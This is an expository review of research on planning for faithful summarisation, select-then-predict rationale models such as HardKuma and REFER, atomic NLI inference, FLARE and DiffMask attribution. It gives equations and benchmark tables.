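The blueprint and citation models needed training on specially prepared plans. In *Enhancing Long Document Long Form Summarisation with Self-Planning*, Du, Saxena and colleagues (2025) instead ask a language model to make its own plan, a list of 30 key sentences, or highlights. All the authors, who include Perez-Beltrachini, Minervini and Titov, are at Edinburgh.

In the one-pass procedure, a single prompt instructs the model to list the highlights and then write a summary that focuses only on them. In the two-stage procedure, the model first lists the highlights. It then receives a new prompt, without the earlier exchange, that contains the full document and the list and instructs it to write a summary focusing only on the listed points.

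Du and colleagues define highlights as sentences from the document, but many of their examples are paraphrases. The model used a rambling discussion about the design of a remote control to write that the industrial designer "noted that printed circuit boards are cheap to make". This highlight is more useful than the original remark because it is clear and identifies who made the point. But a paraphrase can contain mistakes, and the reader still has to find the passage it came from.

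The researchers compared these procedures with direct prompting and with two other ways to choose highlights for the two-stage procedure. LexRank, a method from 2004, picks the sentences most central to a document, based on their similarity to its other sentences. ContextCite removes parts of the document, measures how much the probability of the model's original summary changes, and highlights the sentences that most influenced that summary.

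The experiments used 300 government reports from GovReport and 272 examples from QMSum, where the task is to summarize a meeting in answer to a query. FActScores are given here as percentages, with GPT-4o mini as the judge.

| Model | Highlights | GovReport: SummaC | GovReport: FActScore | QMSum: SummaC | QMSum: FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 53.48 | 78.80 | 36.61 | 71.62 |
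| Llama 3.1 8B | LexRank | 64.24 | 77.13 | 37.11 | 70.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ContextCite | 59.77 | 76.87 | 36.45 | 69.75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | One-pass | 59.23 | 88.45 | 38.39 | 77.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Two-stage | 65.68 | 83.38 | 36.51 | 76.88 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 47.97 | 89.99 | 37.88 | 81.57 |
| Qwen3-8B | LexRank | 59.02 | 88.65 | 37.97 | 81.73 |
| Qwen3-8B | ContextCite | 56.34 | 88.34 | 37.49 | 79.42 |
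| Qwen3-8B | One-pass | 46.54 | 85.70 | 39.39 | 85.01 |
| Qwen3-8B | Two-stage | 65.73 | 91.07 | 38.23 | 86.28 |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 48.14 | 90.33 | 37.01 | 80.02 |
| Qwen3-32B | LexRank | 56.19 | 87.67 | 37.12 | 79.62 |
| Qwen3-32B | One-pass | 50.23 | 86.41 | 38.25 | 76.21 |
| Qwen3-32B | Two-stage | 60.82 | 89.98 | 36.88 | 83.36 |

For Qwen3-8B on GovReport, the two-stage procedure raised SummaC from 47.97 to 65.73, but FActScore only from 89.99 to 91.07. FActScore had little room to rise, but the LexRank results suggest another reason for the gap. For all three models, LexRank's highlights raised SummaC on GovReport by 8 to 11 points while slightly lowering FActScore. Much of the SummaC gain therefore seems to come from having any list of source sentences in the prompt, probably because the model then stays closer to their wording.

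The summaries also became longer, from an average of 491 tokens to 709 for Qwen3-8B. If the number of facts grew in proportion, the average summary had about 29% more unsupported facts than before, even though they made up a smaller share of its facts. Many readers might still prefer the longer summaries, because they also had more supported facts and ROUGE-L rose from 43.1 to 47.2.

The pattern was reversed on QMSum, where the two-stage procedure changed SummaC by less than half a point but raised FActScore by 3.3 to 5.3 points for all three models. This is better evidence that self-planning reduces errors, because closeness to the source's wording can't easily explain the FActScore gains. But highlights may not be the best form of plan even on this dataset. Llama had a higher FActScore (81.79) with SumCoT, an earlier method in which the model answers a fixed list of questions about people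 and events before it writes the summary.

The one-pass results were inconsistent across models. On GovReport, Llama had its best FActScore with this procedure, but its summaries were much shorter than with direct prompting. Both Qwen models lost about four points. Du and colleagues recommend two stages for long documents with a lot of information, and the Qwen results support this.

ContextCite's highlights led to a lower FActScore than direct prompting in all four comparisons. Sentences that influenced the first summary are not necessarily a good guide for the second. If the licence sentence caused the first summary's error of 60 people, ContextCite could select that sentence, and the second summary might repeat the error. ContextCite also required more compute, taking about ten hours on four GPUs for the GovReport examples with Qwen3-8B, while generating highlights or summaries took at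 most an hour on two.

For one meeting, ContextCite's highlights included "Mm-hmm" and "Yeah". These are useless in a plan, but they may still correctly identify what influenced the model. The model's own highlights look much more sensible, though they aren't evidence that the model used them to write the summary. The second prompt still contains the full document, so the model could have drawn on other passages, and Du and colleagues report no test of whether altering a highlight changes the summary.

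### When the plan has the same errors

In *Exploration of Plan-Guided Summarization for Narrative Texts*, Grenander, Varia and colleagues (2025) found that planning did not make summaries of stories more faithful. Grenander, who is at Edinburgh, did this work as an intern at Amazon's AWS AI Labs. The team trained Phi-3.5-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, on short stories and on the television transcripts that Narayan and colleagues had used. They tried three kinds of plan: blueprints, lists of main events, and a combination of the two. Claude 3.5 Sonnet used the reference summaries to write the event lists for training.

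Automatic scores gave contradictory results, so two of the paper's authors read five of the short stories and checked the summaries against them. The table gives the percentages of claims that the story supported, main events that the summary covered, and plan items that appeared in the summary.

| Plan | Version | Claims supported | Events covered | Plan followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 75.3 | 46.8 | – |
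| Blueprint | End-to-end | 68.0 | 36.8 | 70.0 |
| Blueprint | Multi-task | 78.4 | 56.4 | 14.0 |
| Events | End-to-end | 74.1 | 43.2 | 91.7 |
| Events | Multi-task | 74.2 | 57.0 | 71.9 |
| Both | End-to-end | 71.3 | 37.7 | 97.8 |
| Both | Multi-task | 77.4 | 64.1 | 64.8 |
| Events, written by Claude | End-to-end | 84.6 | 74.2 | 87.8 |

Five stories are too few for differences of a few points to mean much. But the end-to-end model with event plans followed 92% of its plan and was no more faithful than the model without plans, because the plans contained hallucinations about as often as the summaries did.

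In the last row, the researchers replaced the model's plans with Claude's. The share of supported claims rose by about ten points, so poor plans were clearly part of the problem. Claude's plans had an unfair advantage because they were written from human summaries, which a real system would not have. Even so, about 15% of the claims were unsupported. The model tended to follow the plan for a while and then invent content.

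This result conflicts less with the blueprint paper than it first appears to. Narayan and colleagues found a large gain on television transcripts only with the iterative version. The end-to-end and multi-task versions, the two that Grenander and colleagues tested fully, brought almost no gain. Grenander and colleagues also tried an iterative version with event plans but dropped it after it scored poorly.

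The type of document probably matters as well. A government report usually states its main points outright, so a model can find a good plan item by picking the right sentence. But for a story, the model has to piece together the plot from events and conversations thousands of words apart. In one summary, the model treated the leader of a group of aliens and a man in a red sash as two people when they were the same character. A model that misidentifies characters will make the same mistake in its plan.

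*Explanatory Summarization with Discourse-Driven Planning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), from Saarland University and Edinburgh (Lapata), offers some support for this view. Liu and colleagues trained Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, to summarise research papers for lay readers. Multi-task blueprints raised SummaC on all three datasets, from 64.1 to 72.4 on one and by about two points on the others. Mistral is larger than Phi-3.5-mini, though, so the subject matter may not be the only reason. SummaC is also a doubtful guide here. Human summaries scored only 45 to 53, below every model trained for the task, because their writers had added explanations that were not in the papers. When Liu and colleagues also checked unsupported sentences against Wikipedia, the human scores rose to between 82 and 85.

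Liu and colleagues tested whether their plans, which consist of questions for the summary to answer with explanations, affected the output. When they deleted the questions that called for one type of explanation, the share of the summary made up of such explanations fell from 7.9% to 2.1% on one dataset. This is good evidence that the model used the plan, but it doesn't show whether the explanations were right.

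A plan can also improve a text by bringing in information that the model lacks. In *Analysis of Plan-based Retrieval for Grounded Text Generation*, Godbole, Monath and colleagues (2024) had models write biographies and descriptions of events. (The study is from the University of Southern California and Google and has no Edinburgh connection.) After one web search, the model planned its paragraphs, then used the plan to make further searches. For one set of events, the score on the strictest measure of how well the search results supported the text rose from 74.5 to 90.0. Doubling the number of results from the first search raised it only to 75.4, so the improvement came from the more specific searches.

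A plan adds no new information for a summariser that already has the whole document in its prompt, but it can direct the summariser's attention to the right passages and give a checker something to correct. Copying questions from the passages and deleting unanswerable ones both tied the plan more closely to the source and improved the results. Phi-3.5-mini had neither safeguard when it wrote its plans for the stories. The models in the highlights study didn't either, yet they made fewer errors on meetings, perhaps because a single remark in a meeting is easier to restate correctly than a plot. Du and colleagues suggest extending their method to long narratives, which would test that explanation directly.

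## Models whose predictions must pass through their explanations

A summariser with a content plan can usually still read the whole document, so nothing forces it to use the plan. In the stricter select-then-predict models, one network, the selector, reads the whole text and picks some of its words as the rationale. A second network, the predictor, makes the prediction from only those words.

For example, a 12-word film review might read, "The cast is superb, but the plot is dull and too long." If the selector keeps only "dull" and "too long" and the predictor answers "negative", a reader can see every word the predictor received.

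*Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (Bastings, Aziz and Titov, 2019) takes this design from a 2016 paper by Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola and introduces a better way to train it. Bastings and Aziz were at Amsterdam, and Titov was at both Amsterdam and Edinburgh.

### Training the selector

The selector gives each word a weight, 1 to keep it or 0 to drop it. Neural networks learn by following gradients, but an all-or-nothing choice has no useful gradient because a tiny change to the selector usually doesn't change the choice. Lei and colleagues trained the selector with REINFORCE, which samples selections at random and makes the successful ones more probable. Bastings and colleagues instead draw each weight from a distribution that often gives exactly 0 or 1 but otherwise varies smoothly between them.

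They start from the Kumaraswamy distribution, which covers the numbers strictly between 0 and 1. Its shape depends on two positive parameters, $a$ and $b$, which the selector sets for each word. The probability of a value below $k$ is

$$F(k) = 1 - (1 - k^a)^b.$$

Drawing a weight takes three steps:

1. Draw a number $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and convert it to a Kumaraswamy value, $k = \big(1-(1-u)^{1/b}\big)^{1/a}$.
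2. Stretch the range so that it starts at $l$, slightly below 0, and ends at $r$, slightly above 1: $t = l + (r-l)k$.
3. Clamp the result, turning everything below 0 into 0 and everything above 1 into 1.

All the randomness comes from $u$. For a given $u$, the gradient shows how the weight changes with $a$ and $b$, so the two networks can learn together without REINFORCE. Bastings and colleagues call the weight's distribution HardKuma. A weight is exactly 0 when $t$ is 0 or less, which happens with probability $F\big(\tfrac{-l}{r-l}\big)$.

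The simplest case is $a = b = 1$, where $F(k) = k$ and all values are equally likely. Stretching the range to (−0.1, 1.1) makes it 1.2 wide, with 0.1 of that below 0, so the weight is exactly 0 with probability 0.1/1.2, or about 8%. It is exactly 1 equally often. Other parameters let the selector be much more decisive:

| $a$ | $b$ | Exactly 0 | In between | Exactly 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8.3% | 83.3% | 8.3% |
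| 0.5 | 0.5 | 15.7% | 63.7% | 20.6% |
| 0.1 | 3 | 98.9% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.0% | 13.7% | 86.3% |

The same formula gives the expected number of words kept, which is the sum over all words of one minus the probability of a zero. If every word in the film review had $a = b = 1$, the selector would keep 11 of the 12 on average. Some limit is necessary, because a selector that keeps everything turns the model back into an ordinary classifier. Lei and colleagues charged a fixed penalty for each word. Bastings and colleagues set a target share $r^*$ and let training find the penalty $\lambda$:

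$$\max_{\lambda}\ \min_{\phi,\theta}\ \mathcal{L}(\phi,\theta) + \lambda\,\big(R(\phi) - r^*\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the prediction loss, $\phi$ and $\theta$ are the parameters of the selector and predictor, and $R$ is the expected share of words kept. The penalty rises while the selector keeps too much and falls when it keeps too little. A similar term limits how often the selection switches between kept and dropped words, which favours keeping whole phrases.

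### Results on reviews and inference

The first experiment used 220,000 beer reviews with separate ratings for aspects such as look, smell and palate. In the test set, annotators had marked the sentences about each aspect. The table shows the percentage of selected words that fell within those sentences. Each method selected 13% or 14% of the text for look and 7% for the other aspects.

| Method | Look | Smell | Palate |
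|---|---|---|---|
| Words with the highest attention weights | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| Lei and colleagues | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |
| HardKuma | 98.1 | 96.8 | 89.8 |

HardKuma did best, most clearly on palate, but these numbers measure only plausibility. The case for faithfulness rests on the design.

HardKuma reached 45.8% accuracy on film reviews with five sentiment classes while keeping about 40% of the text. The REINFORCE version reached 42.2%, and a model that read the full text reached 47.4%. When the selector could keep only about a quarter of the words, it mostly dropped those that people had rated neutral.

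For natural language inference, Bastings and colleagues applied HardKuma to the links between words in the premise and words in the hypothesis. The model used only 8.5% of the possible links and scored 85.5%, compared with 86.5% for ordinary attention. The explanation is a set of word pairs, such as a word in the premise and its opposite in the hypothesis.

Accuracy fell much more on some other tasks. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, compared the error rates of select-then-predict models with those of similar models that read the full text. The Bastings model made 3% more errors than its full-text counterpart on five-class film reviews, but 85% more on questions about medical evidence and almost three times as many when classifying news by topic.

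### What the design guarantees

For a text $x$, a selector $g$ and a predictor $f$, the prediction is $f(g(x) \odot x)$, where $\odot$ multiplies each word's vector by the weight the selector gives it. A word with weight 0 reaches the predictor as a vector of zeros, so its identity cannot affect what the predictor does with a given selection. This guarantees only that the predictor receives no words outside the rationale.

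It does not extend to the selector, which reads every word. Changing "superb" to "awful" in the film review might lead the selector to keep different words and so reverse the prediction, even if "superb" was never in the rationale.

The predictor also receives slightly more information than a list of the kept words. The zeros keep their places in the sequence, so the predictor can detect where the kept words were and how many words the selector dropped. Weights can be fractions at test time too, and a reader who sees only highlighted words would not see the difference between a weight of 0.3 and a weight of 1.

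### How the selection can carry the answer

Because the selector reads the whole text, it could predict the answer itself and encode it in its choice of words. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) gives a simple example in which the selector picks the first word of every text in one class and the last word of every text in the other. The predictor can then be right every time, even though the one-word rationale explains nothing.

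Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) show this in *Have We Learned to Explain?* with images of handwritten digits. L2X, an existing method that also trains its selector and predictor together, classified the digits with 96% accuracy from a single pixel. The pixel's position can identify the digit even though its brightness alone cannot. The images are 28 by 28 pixels, so the choice of one pixel can carry up to $\log_2 784 \approx 9.6$ bits, and naming a digit takes only 3.3. Jethani and colleagues also prove that when the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, selecting at most one feature is optimal under training that rewards short selections.

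A sentence has fewer positions, but the choice of one word out of 20 can carry 4.3 bits, more than the 2.3 bits needed to distinguish five sentiment classes.

To test whether the Bastings model had learned such a code, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier to guess the model's decisions from the pattern of kept and dropped positions, without any of the words. It was right 62.8% of the time on film reviews with two classes, where chance is 50%, and 42.4% on news with four topics, where chance is 25%. This shows that the pattern contains some information about the decision, but not that the predictor uses it. The same test on the news gave 35.4% for FRESH, a method that trains the selector and predictor separately, so the selector can't adapt to the predictor. Some of the link between pattern and decision may therefore arise without a code, for instance if sports reports put the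 words that reveal their topic earlier than business reports do.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe how a selector could hide the reason for a prediction without using an odd-looking code, such as stray pixels or first words. In their example, a review reads "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, so it passes on "disappointed", which the predictor treats as negative. If the film had been about Hawaii, the prediction would have been positive. The rationale looks plausible because "disappointed" is a negative word, but it omits "Iran", the word that determined the prediction.

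A selector can also omit a feature after using it to choose which other features to pass on. In a medical example from Jethani and colleagues, a blood test for heart injury determines whether heart imaging or a chest X-ray better predicts a patient's risk. A selector can read the blood test and pass on only the relevant image, so the test affects every prediction but never appears in an explanation.

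### Possible remedies

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* adds a third network that tries to predict the label from the words the selector left out. Training penalises the selector when this network does nearly as well as the predictor. A selector that sends only the first or last word is penalised because the real evidence is still among the unselected words. The paper proves that a rationale that is sufficient, compact and leaves little evidence in the unselected words is an optimal solution under this training.

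However, *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) points out that the selector could include the coded signal along with all the real evidence. The predictor might then use only the signal, and the rationale would look more convincing than before.

Jethani and colleagues' method, REAL-X, trains the predictor on random subsets of the input, so that it learns what those features normally indicate and cannot adapt to a particular selector. A related tool, EVAL-X, hides each feature half the time during training and then checks the selections of other methods. This training handles the single-pixel problem well, because the pixel's position has no special meaning for a predictor trained this way. It doesn't solve the "Iran" problem, because a predictor trained without the selector would also treat "disappointed" as negative.

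A third proposal, Jacovi and Goldberg's predict-select-verify design, reverses the order. The predictor first decides from the full text. The selector then looks for words that lead the same predictor to the same decision, and a final step checks that they do. The selector doesn't affect the decision, so it has nothing to signal and accuracy does not fall. However, the check guarantees only that the chosen words are enough to produce the decision. Other words may have produced it originally, so "disappointed" could still pass the check for the film about Iran.

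Zheng and colleagues object that a predictor may behave arbitrarily on text with most of its words missing (Jacovi and Goldberg try to prevent this by including such texts in training). They prefer a selector that people can understand, and they tested whether the Bastings selector is one. They replaced single words in film reviews with near-synonyms, such as "story" with "narrative". Among the replacements that left the prediction unchanged, about a third changed the rationale, and over 70% of the changes in selection were at words other than the one replaced. Graduate students who knew machine learning then tried to match rationales to the original and altered sentences. They got 45 of 80 right, about what guessing would give. An unstable selector isn't necessarily sending signals to the predictor, but these results make it hard to argue that anyone would notice if it were.

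Even without a code, joint training can settle on poor rationales. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) explains that a predictor that has seen only bad selections does better on them than on good ones it has not seen, so training reinforces the bad ones. The paper's fix, A2R, adds a second predictor that reads the whole text through soft attention weights, and it ties those weights to the selection. Several other fixes followed, but *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) reports that rationales were still poor when the networks were pretrained language models.

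### REFER: training for reliance on the rationale

Ghasemi Madani and Minervini (2023), in *REFER*, gave up the strict guarantee to keep accuracy. Ghasemi Madani was at Bologna and Minervini at Edinburgh. An extractor scores the words and keeps the top $k$%, while the task model learns to predict from the full text. Three additional losses connect them:

- Sufficiency penalises the system if the rationale alone predicts the label worse than the full text does.
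- Comprehensiveness penalises it if the text still predicts the label well after the rationale has been removed.
- Plausibility penalises it if the rationale differs from words that people marked.

Keeping the top $k$% of words is another all-or-nothing choice. To train through it, REFER selects words twice, once using the current scores and once using scores adjusted based on the loss, and uses the difference between the two selections in place of a gradient. Minervini and others had developed this technique earlier.

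The table compares REFER with two select-then-predict models and with an ordinary classifier whose rationale comes from an attribution method applied afterwards. e-SNLI is an inference dataset, and CoS-E consists of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Macro F1 is the F1 score averaged over the classes.

| Model | e-SNLI, macro F1 | CoS-E, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 90.8 | 63.6 |
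| FRESH | 72.9 | 24.8 |
| A2R | 52.7 | 21.8 |
| REFER | 91.1 | 64.2 |

REFER lost no accuracy, but its task model can still use any word in the text, so its reliance on the rationale has to be measured. On e-SNLI, removing the rationale lowered the model's confidence by 0.31, while keeping only the rationale lowered it by 0.04. On CoS-E the figures were 0.12 and 0.15, so the model seems to have depended on the other words at least as much as on the rationale. REFER's combined score for accuracy, faithfulness and plausibility was well ahead of the best rival's on e-SNLI (0.96 against 0.84) but slightly behind on CoS-E (0.808 against 0.813).

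The rationales were also less reliable when the model was wrong. Keeping only the rationale lowered confidence by 0.16 for wrong predictions, compared with 0.05 for correct ones, though the words chosen for wrong predictions still matched the words people marked fairly well. A sensible-looking highlight could easily mislead someone looking for the cause of an error.

### Atomic inference: fixed rules over separate facts

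*Atomic Inference for NLI with Generated Facts as Atoms* (Stacey, Minervini and colleagues, 2023) does have a strict guarantee, but for a different step. Stacey was at Imperial College London, and Minervini was the Edinburgh co-author. GPT-3 splits the premise into single facts, and a smaller model, DeBERTa, compares each fact with the hypothesis separately. Fixed rules then determine the label from these comparisons. The label is contradiction if any fact contradicts the hypothesis, entailment if none contradicts it but at least one entails it, and neutral otherwise.

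For the ferry article, one fact would be "Lifeboats took off all 48 passengers." If DeBERTa classifies this as contradicting "Lifeboats took off 60 people" and finds no other contradiction, anyone can see that this classification decided the outcome.

No one had labelled the individual facts, so DeBERTa had to learn from labels for whole premises. For each fact $i$ it produces a contradiction score $\tilde a_i$ between 0 and 1, and part of the training loss is

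$$\big(\max_i \tilde a_i - y\big)^2,$$

where $y$ is 1 if the premise contradicts the hypothesis and 0 otherwise. At least one score must therefore be high in a contradiction, and all of them must be low in other cases. A similar loss covers entailment. At test time, a score above 0.5 counts as a yes.

The rules are completely transparent, but the two models that supply their inputs are not. GPT-3 can omit or invent a fact, and nothing explains why DeBERTa accepts or rejects one. As with SummaC, no step combines evidence, so the separate facts about passengers and crew cannot together support "There were 60 people on the ferry." To reduce this problem, Stacey and colleagues had GPT-3 write one extra fact at test time after reading the hypothesis. If that fact were "The ferry had 48 passengers and 12 crew, 60 people in all", the system would get the right answer, but GPT-3 would have done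 the reasoning the method was meant to expose.

The table compares DeBERTa reading the whole premise with the full atomic system. Both learned from ANLI, a set of deliberately difficult examples.

| Test set | Whole premise | Atomic inference |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | 58.5 | 60.7 |
| ConTRoL | 53.7 | 49.1 |
| RTE | 85.0 | 80.8 |
| WNLI | 59.6 | 70.7 |

Part of the gain on ANLI comes from the training method, since the same architecture scored 59.3% without splitting the premise. The gain disappeared with a larger version of DeBERTa, which scored 68.1% on whole premises and 67.7% with atomic inference. The losses on ConTRoL and RTE are a greater concern, because a deployed system will often process text unlike its training data.

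### FLARE: a logic program without a solver

*FLARE* (Arakelyan, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) applies a related idea to answering questions with a large language model. Arakelyan was at Copenhagen and NVIDIA, and Minervini was again the Edinburgh co-author. In earlier methods, the model translated a question into a program, which a separate solver then ran. The answer must then follow from the program, much as the label follows from the facts in atomic inference, although the translation remains unexplained. But many questions are hard to translate into a program, such as "Do all parts of the aloe vera plant taste good?"

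In FLARE, a language model writes a plan and then a program in Prolog, a language whose programs consist of facts, rules and a goal. A Prolog system would search for a way to satisfy the goal, backing up whenever an attempt failed. FLARE leaves out this solver and has the model simulate the search in text before giving its answer. The model can fill in common-sense judgements as it goes, and the program doesn't have to be runnable.

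The same unexplained model writes every step in FLARE, so its answer could contradict its own program. In this respect FLARE is closer to a free-form chain of thought than to a select-then-predict model. Its advantage is that part of the text can be checked. Arakelyan and colleagues ran the programs afterwards and used ROUGE to compare the searches they produced with the ones the model had written. Models whose written searches were closer to the real ones tended to be more accurate.

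This check is limited because, on average, only 67% of the programs ran, and running them gave the correct answer in only 47% of cases. A close match also shows only that the model simulated its program well; the model may not have taken its answer from the simulation. Leaving out the later steps gives better evidence that they matter. When three models answered directly after the plan, their average accuracy on three datasets fell from 61.1% to 49.9%, almost entirely because of school mathematics problems. Part of this drop could still be because the models wrote less before answering.

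The next table gives accuracy averaged over the nine main datasets, which cover mathematics, common-sense questions and family relations. Faithful CoT is one of the earlier methods that use a solver.

| Model | Chain of thought | Faithful CoT | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.4 | 10.8 | 71.5 |
| Command R | 45.1 | 7.6 | 61.6 |
| Command R+ | 59.7 | 12.0 | 70.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 68.6 | 64.3 | 76.3 |

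FLARE's advantage over chain of thought depends heavily on the model. Llama gained 27 points on yes-or-no questions but lost 12 or more on three other datasets. Some of the baselines also look too weak. Command R with chain of thought scored 21% on the yes-or-no questions, where guessing would score about 50%, so the scoring program probably rejected the form of many of its answers. Faithful CoT scored zero on most datasets with the three models other than GPT-3.5, and Arakelyan and colleagues suspect that the models' programs failed to run in the format it required.

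Logic-LM, another method that uses a solver, competed better with FLARE on three sets of logic puzzles. With GPT-4o, FLARE scored 98.9% to Logic-LM's 83.2% on the first set and 88.0% to 87.6% on the second, but 39.8% to 43.0% on the third, which comes from law school admission tests. Letting the model revise its program up to twice raised the last score to 45.0%. Giving up the solver's guarantee therefore brought a large gain in accuracy on only one of the three sets.

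## Finding which inputs a prediction depended on

Unlike the select-then-predict models and REFER, most models aren't designed to produce rationales, so anyone who wants to know which inputs a model relied on has to investigate it after training. Around 2020, researchers at Edinburgh and Amsterdam developed several methods for this. Two of them grew out of erasure, which removes parts of the input and checks whether the prediction changes.

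### The faults of erasure

In its exact form, erasure searches for the largest set of words it can remove without changing the prediction. The remaining words are the explanation. They are enough to produce the prediction, but De Cao and colleagues give two reasons not to rely on this method.

One problem is that testing every subset of a text's words takes too many runs of the model. A text of $n$ words has $2^n$ subsets, more than 33 million for a 25-word sentence. Removing one word at a time takes only $n$ extra runs, but this shortcut fails when any one of several words would be enough for the prediction. In the film review "The cast is superb, but the plot is dull and too long", a model might still answer "negative" without "dull", and also without "too long". Both would then look irrelevant, although the prediction requires at least one of them.

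The other is hindsight bias. Erasure can discard a word that the model used but could have done without. Suppose a model given the whole ferry article gets 60 by adding the passengers and the crew, but would copy the 60 from the licence sentence if it had nothing else. Erasure could keep the licence sentence and discard the two numbers the model added together.

*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) tested models by repeatedly removing the least important word from a text for as long as the prediction stayed the same. People did worse with the remaining fragments than with the original texts. The paper attributes the models' behavior to overconfidence and too much sensitivity to small changes.

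De Cao and colleagues' artificial task shows hindsight bias. The model receives up to ten digits and a query such as "8, 1", and decides whether there are more 8s than 1s. For the sequence 8 3 1 8 5 8 the answer is yes, by three to one. Erasure keeps a single 8, because one 8 and no 1s also gives yes. But the model was right on more than 99% of test sequences, so it must have counted both the 8s and the 1s.

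In this model, a feed-forward layer combines each digit with the query, and a recurrent layer then reads the results in order. The researchers limited the feed-forward layer's output to two numbers per digit so that they could plot it. In the plot, a straight line separated the digits in the query from all the others. The feed-forward layer therefore marks which digits to count, and the recurrent layer counts them. For a query of 8 and 1, a faithful attribution to the feed-forward layer's outputs should give equal shares to every 8 and every 1, and nothing to the other digits.

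### DiffMask

De Cao and colleagues' own method, differentiable masking or DiffMask, replaces the search with small networks that learn to predict which words the model can do without. It has four steps:

1. Run the trained model on a text $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and record its hidden states, the vectors that each layer computes for each word.
2. At each layer $k$ up to a chosen layer $\ell$, a small network reads the hidden state for word $i$ and casts a vote $v_i^{(k)}$, 1 to keep the word or 0 to drop it. The word's gate is the product of the votes, $z_i = \prod_{k=0}^{\ell} v_i^{(k)}$, so a single vote is enough to drop it.
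3. Replace the dropped words with a learned vector $b$, so that the new input is $\hat x_i = z_i x_i + (1-z_i)\,b$.
4. Run the model on the new input and compare its output $\hat y$ with the original output $y$.

A vector of zeros would be a simpler replacement, but nothing guarantees that the model treats zeros as neutral.

Training looks for gates that keep as few words as possible without changing the output by more than a margin $m$:

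$$\min_{\phi,\,b}\ \sum_{x} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[z_i \neq 0] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(y \,\|\, \hat y) \le m \ \text{ for every } x.$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the parameters of the small networks, and $D$ measures the difference between the two outputs. A strict constraint is hard to train with, so De Cao and colleagues turn it into a penalty whose weight $\lambda$ adjusts itself:

$$\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \min_{\phi,\,b}\ \sum_{x} \Big( \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[z_i \neq 0] + \lambda\,\big(D(y \,\|\, \hat y) - m\big) \Big).$$

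Bastings and colleagues had used the same technique to limit the share of words kept, but they trained their model on its task at the same time, whereas DiffMask keeps the model under study fixed.

All-or-nothing gates need the same kind of workaround as HardKuma, here with another distribution, the Hard Concrete. For each vote, a small network sets a number $\gamma$, and the vote comes from a uniform random number $u$:

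$$s = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log u - \log(1-u) + \gamma}{\tau}\right), \qquad v = \min\big(1, \max(0,\ l + (r-l)\,s)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. With the researchers' settings ($l=-0.2$, $r=1$ and $\tau=0.2$), the probability that a vote is exactly 0 works out as $1/(1+e^{\gamma+0.32})$. That is 0.5% for $\gamma=5$, 42% for $\gamma=0$ and 99% for $\gamma=-5$. Training starts near 5, so the gates keep almost everything at first. After training, a word's attribution score is the probability that its gate is not 0, because even a small fraction lets some information through.

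DiffMask counters hindsight bias by using the same small networks for every text, which De Cao and colleagues call amortisation. Erasure can find a special solution for each text, but these networks have to learn a general rule from the hidden states alone. In the toy task, a small network at the embedding layer receives the digit but not the query, so it can't tell whether the digit will matter, and DiffMask keeps them all. After the feed-forward layer, every 8 in a sequence has the same hidden state, so the network must treat all the 8s alike. Keeping the 8s and dropping the 1s would change the model's answer from no to yes for a sequence with one 8 and three 1s. The only rule that works across the whole dataset is to keep both digits in the query.

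The researchers compared methods by measuring the Jensen–Shannon divergence between each method's attributions and the correct ones. The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 0.69 for distributions with no overlap. DiffMask scored 0.00 and exact erasure 0.27. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, also scored 0.27. Two methods that add noise and fit each example separately scored 0.18 and 0.24. The task suits DiffMask particularly well because the toy model has a layer that perfectly separates relevant digits from irrelevant ones, which a large language model may not have.

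### Results on sentiment and question answering

De Cao and colleagues tested how well the relaxed gates reproduced an exact search on film reviews. They used a small recurrent classifier and only sentences of up to 25 words (about 54% of the data), because exact search took too long on longer ones. For this test they fitted the gates to each sentence separately, as erasure does. The table compares the result with REINFORCE, the sampling method that HardKuma also replaced.

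| Agreement with exact search | REINFORCE | DiffMask gates |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 74.7 | 81.3 |
| Recall | 80.8 | 85.9 |
| F1 | 73.6 | 80.8 |
| Sentences with an optimal solution | 8.8% | 32.7% |

The gates are clearly the better optimiser, even though they missed the optimum for two sentences in three. Their better optimisation isn't evidence of faithfulness, because the target was the output of exact erasure, which has hindsight bias.

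The full method, with amortisation, was then applied to a BERT sentiment classifier. Masking 46% of the words left the F1 score almost unchanged, at 38.3% compared with 37.9% for the full text. Similar scores do not prove that each prediction stayed the same, although the training constraint encourages this. DiffMask dropped determiners, pronouns and punctuation and kept adjectives and nouns.

DiffMask can also mask hidden states instead of words, which helps locate where the model stores information. BERT adds marker tokens at the start and end of a text. The model did not need these markers as inputs, but the hidden states at their positions mattered more than any others. The classifier's final layer uses only the state of the start marker, so information about the other words has to collect there. In the top layers, DiffMask could drop the states of nearly all the actual words.

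The replacement vector can cause errors. When the researchers fitted the masks for hidden states to one example at a time, the vector adapted so closely to that example that the gates dropped every hidden state in every layer. The vector alone then encoded the prediction, much as the position of a single pixel encoded the digit in L2X. With amortisation, each layer's vector is shared across the whole dataset, so it cannot store the answer to each example.

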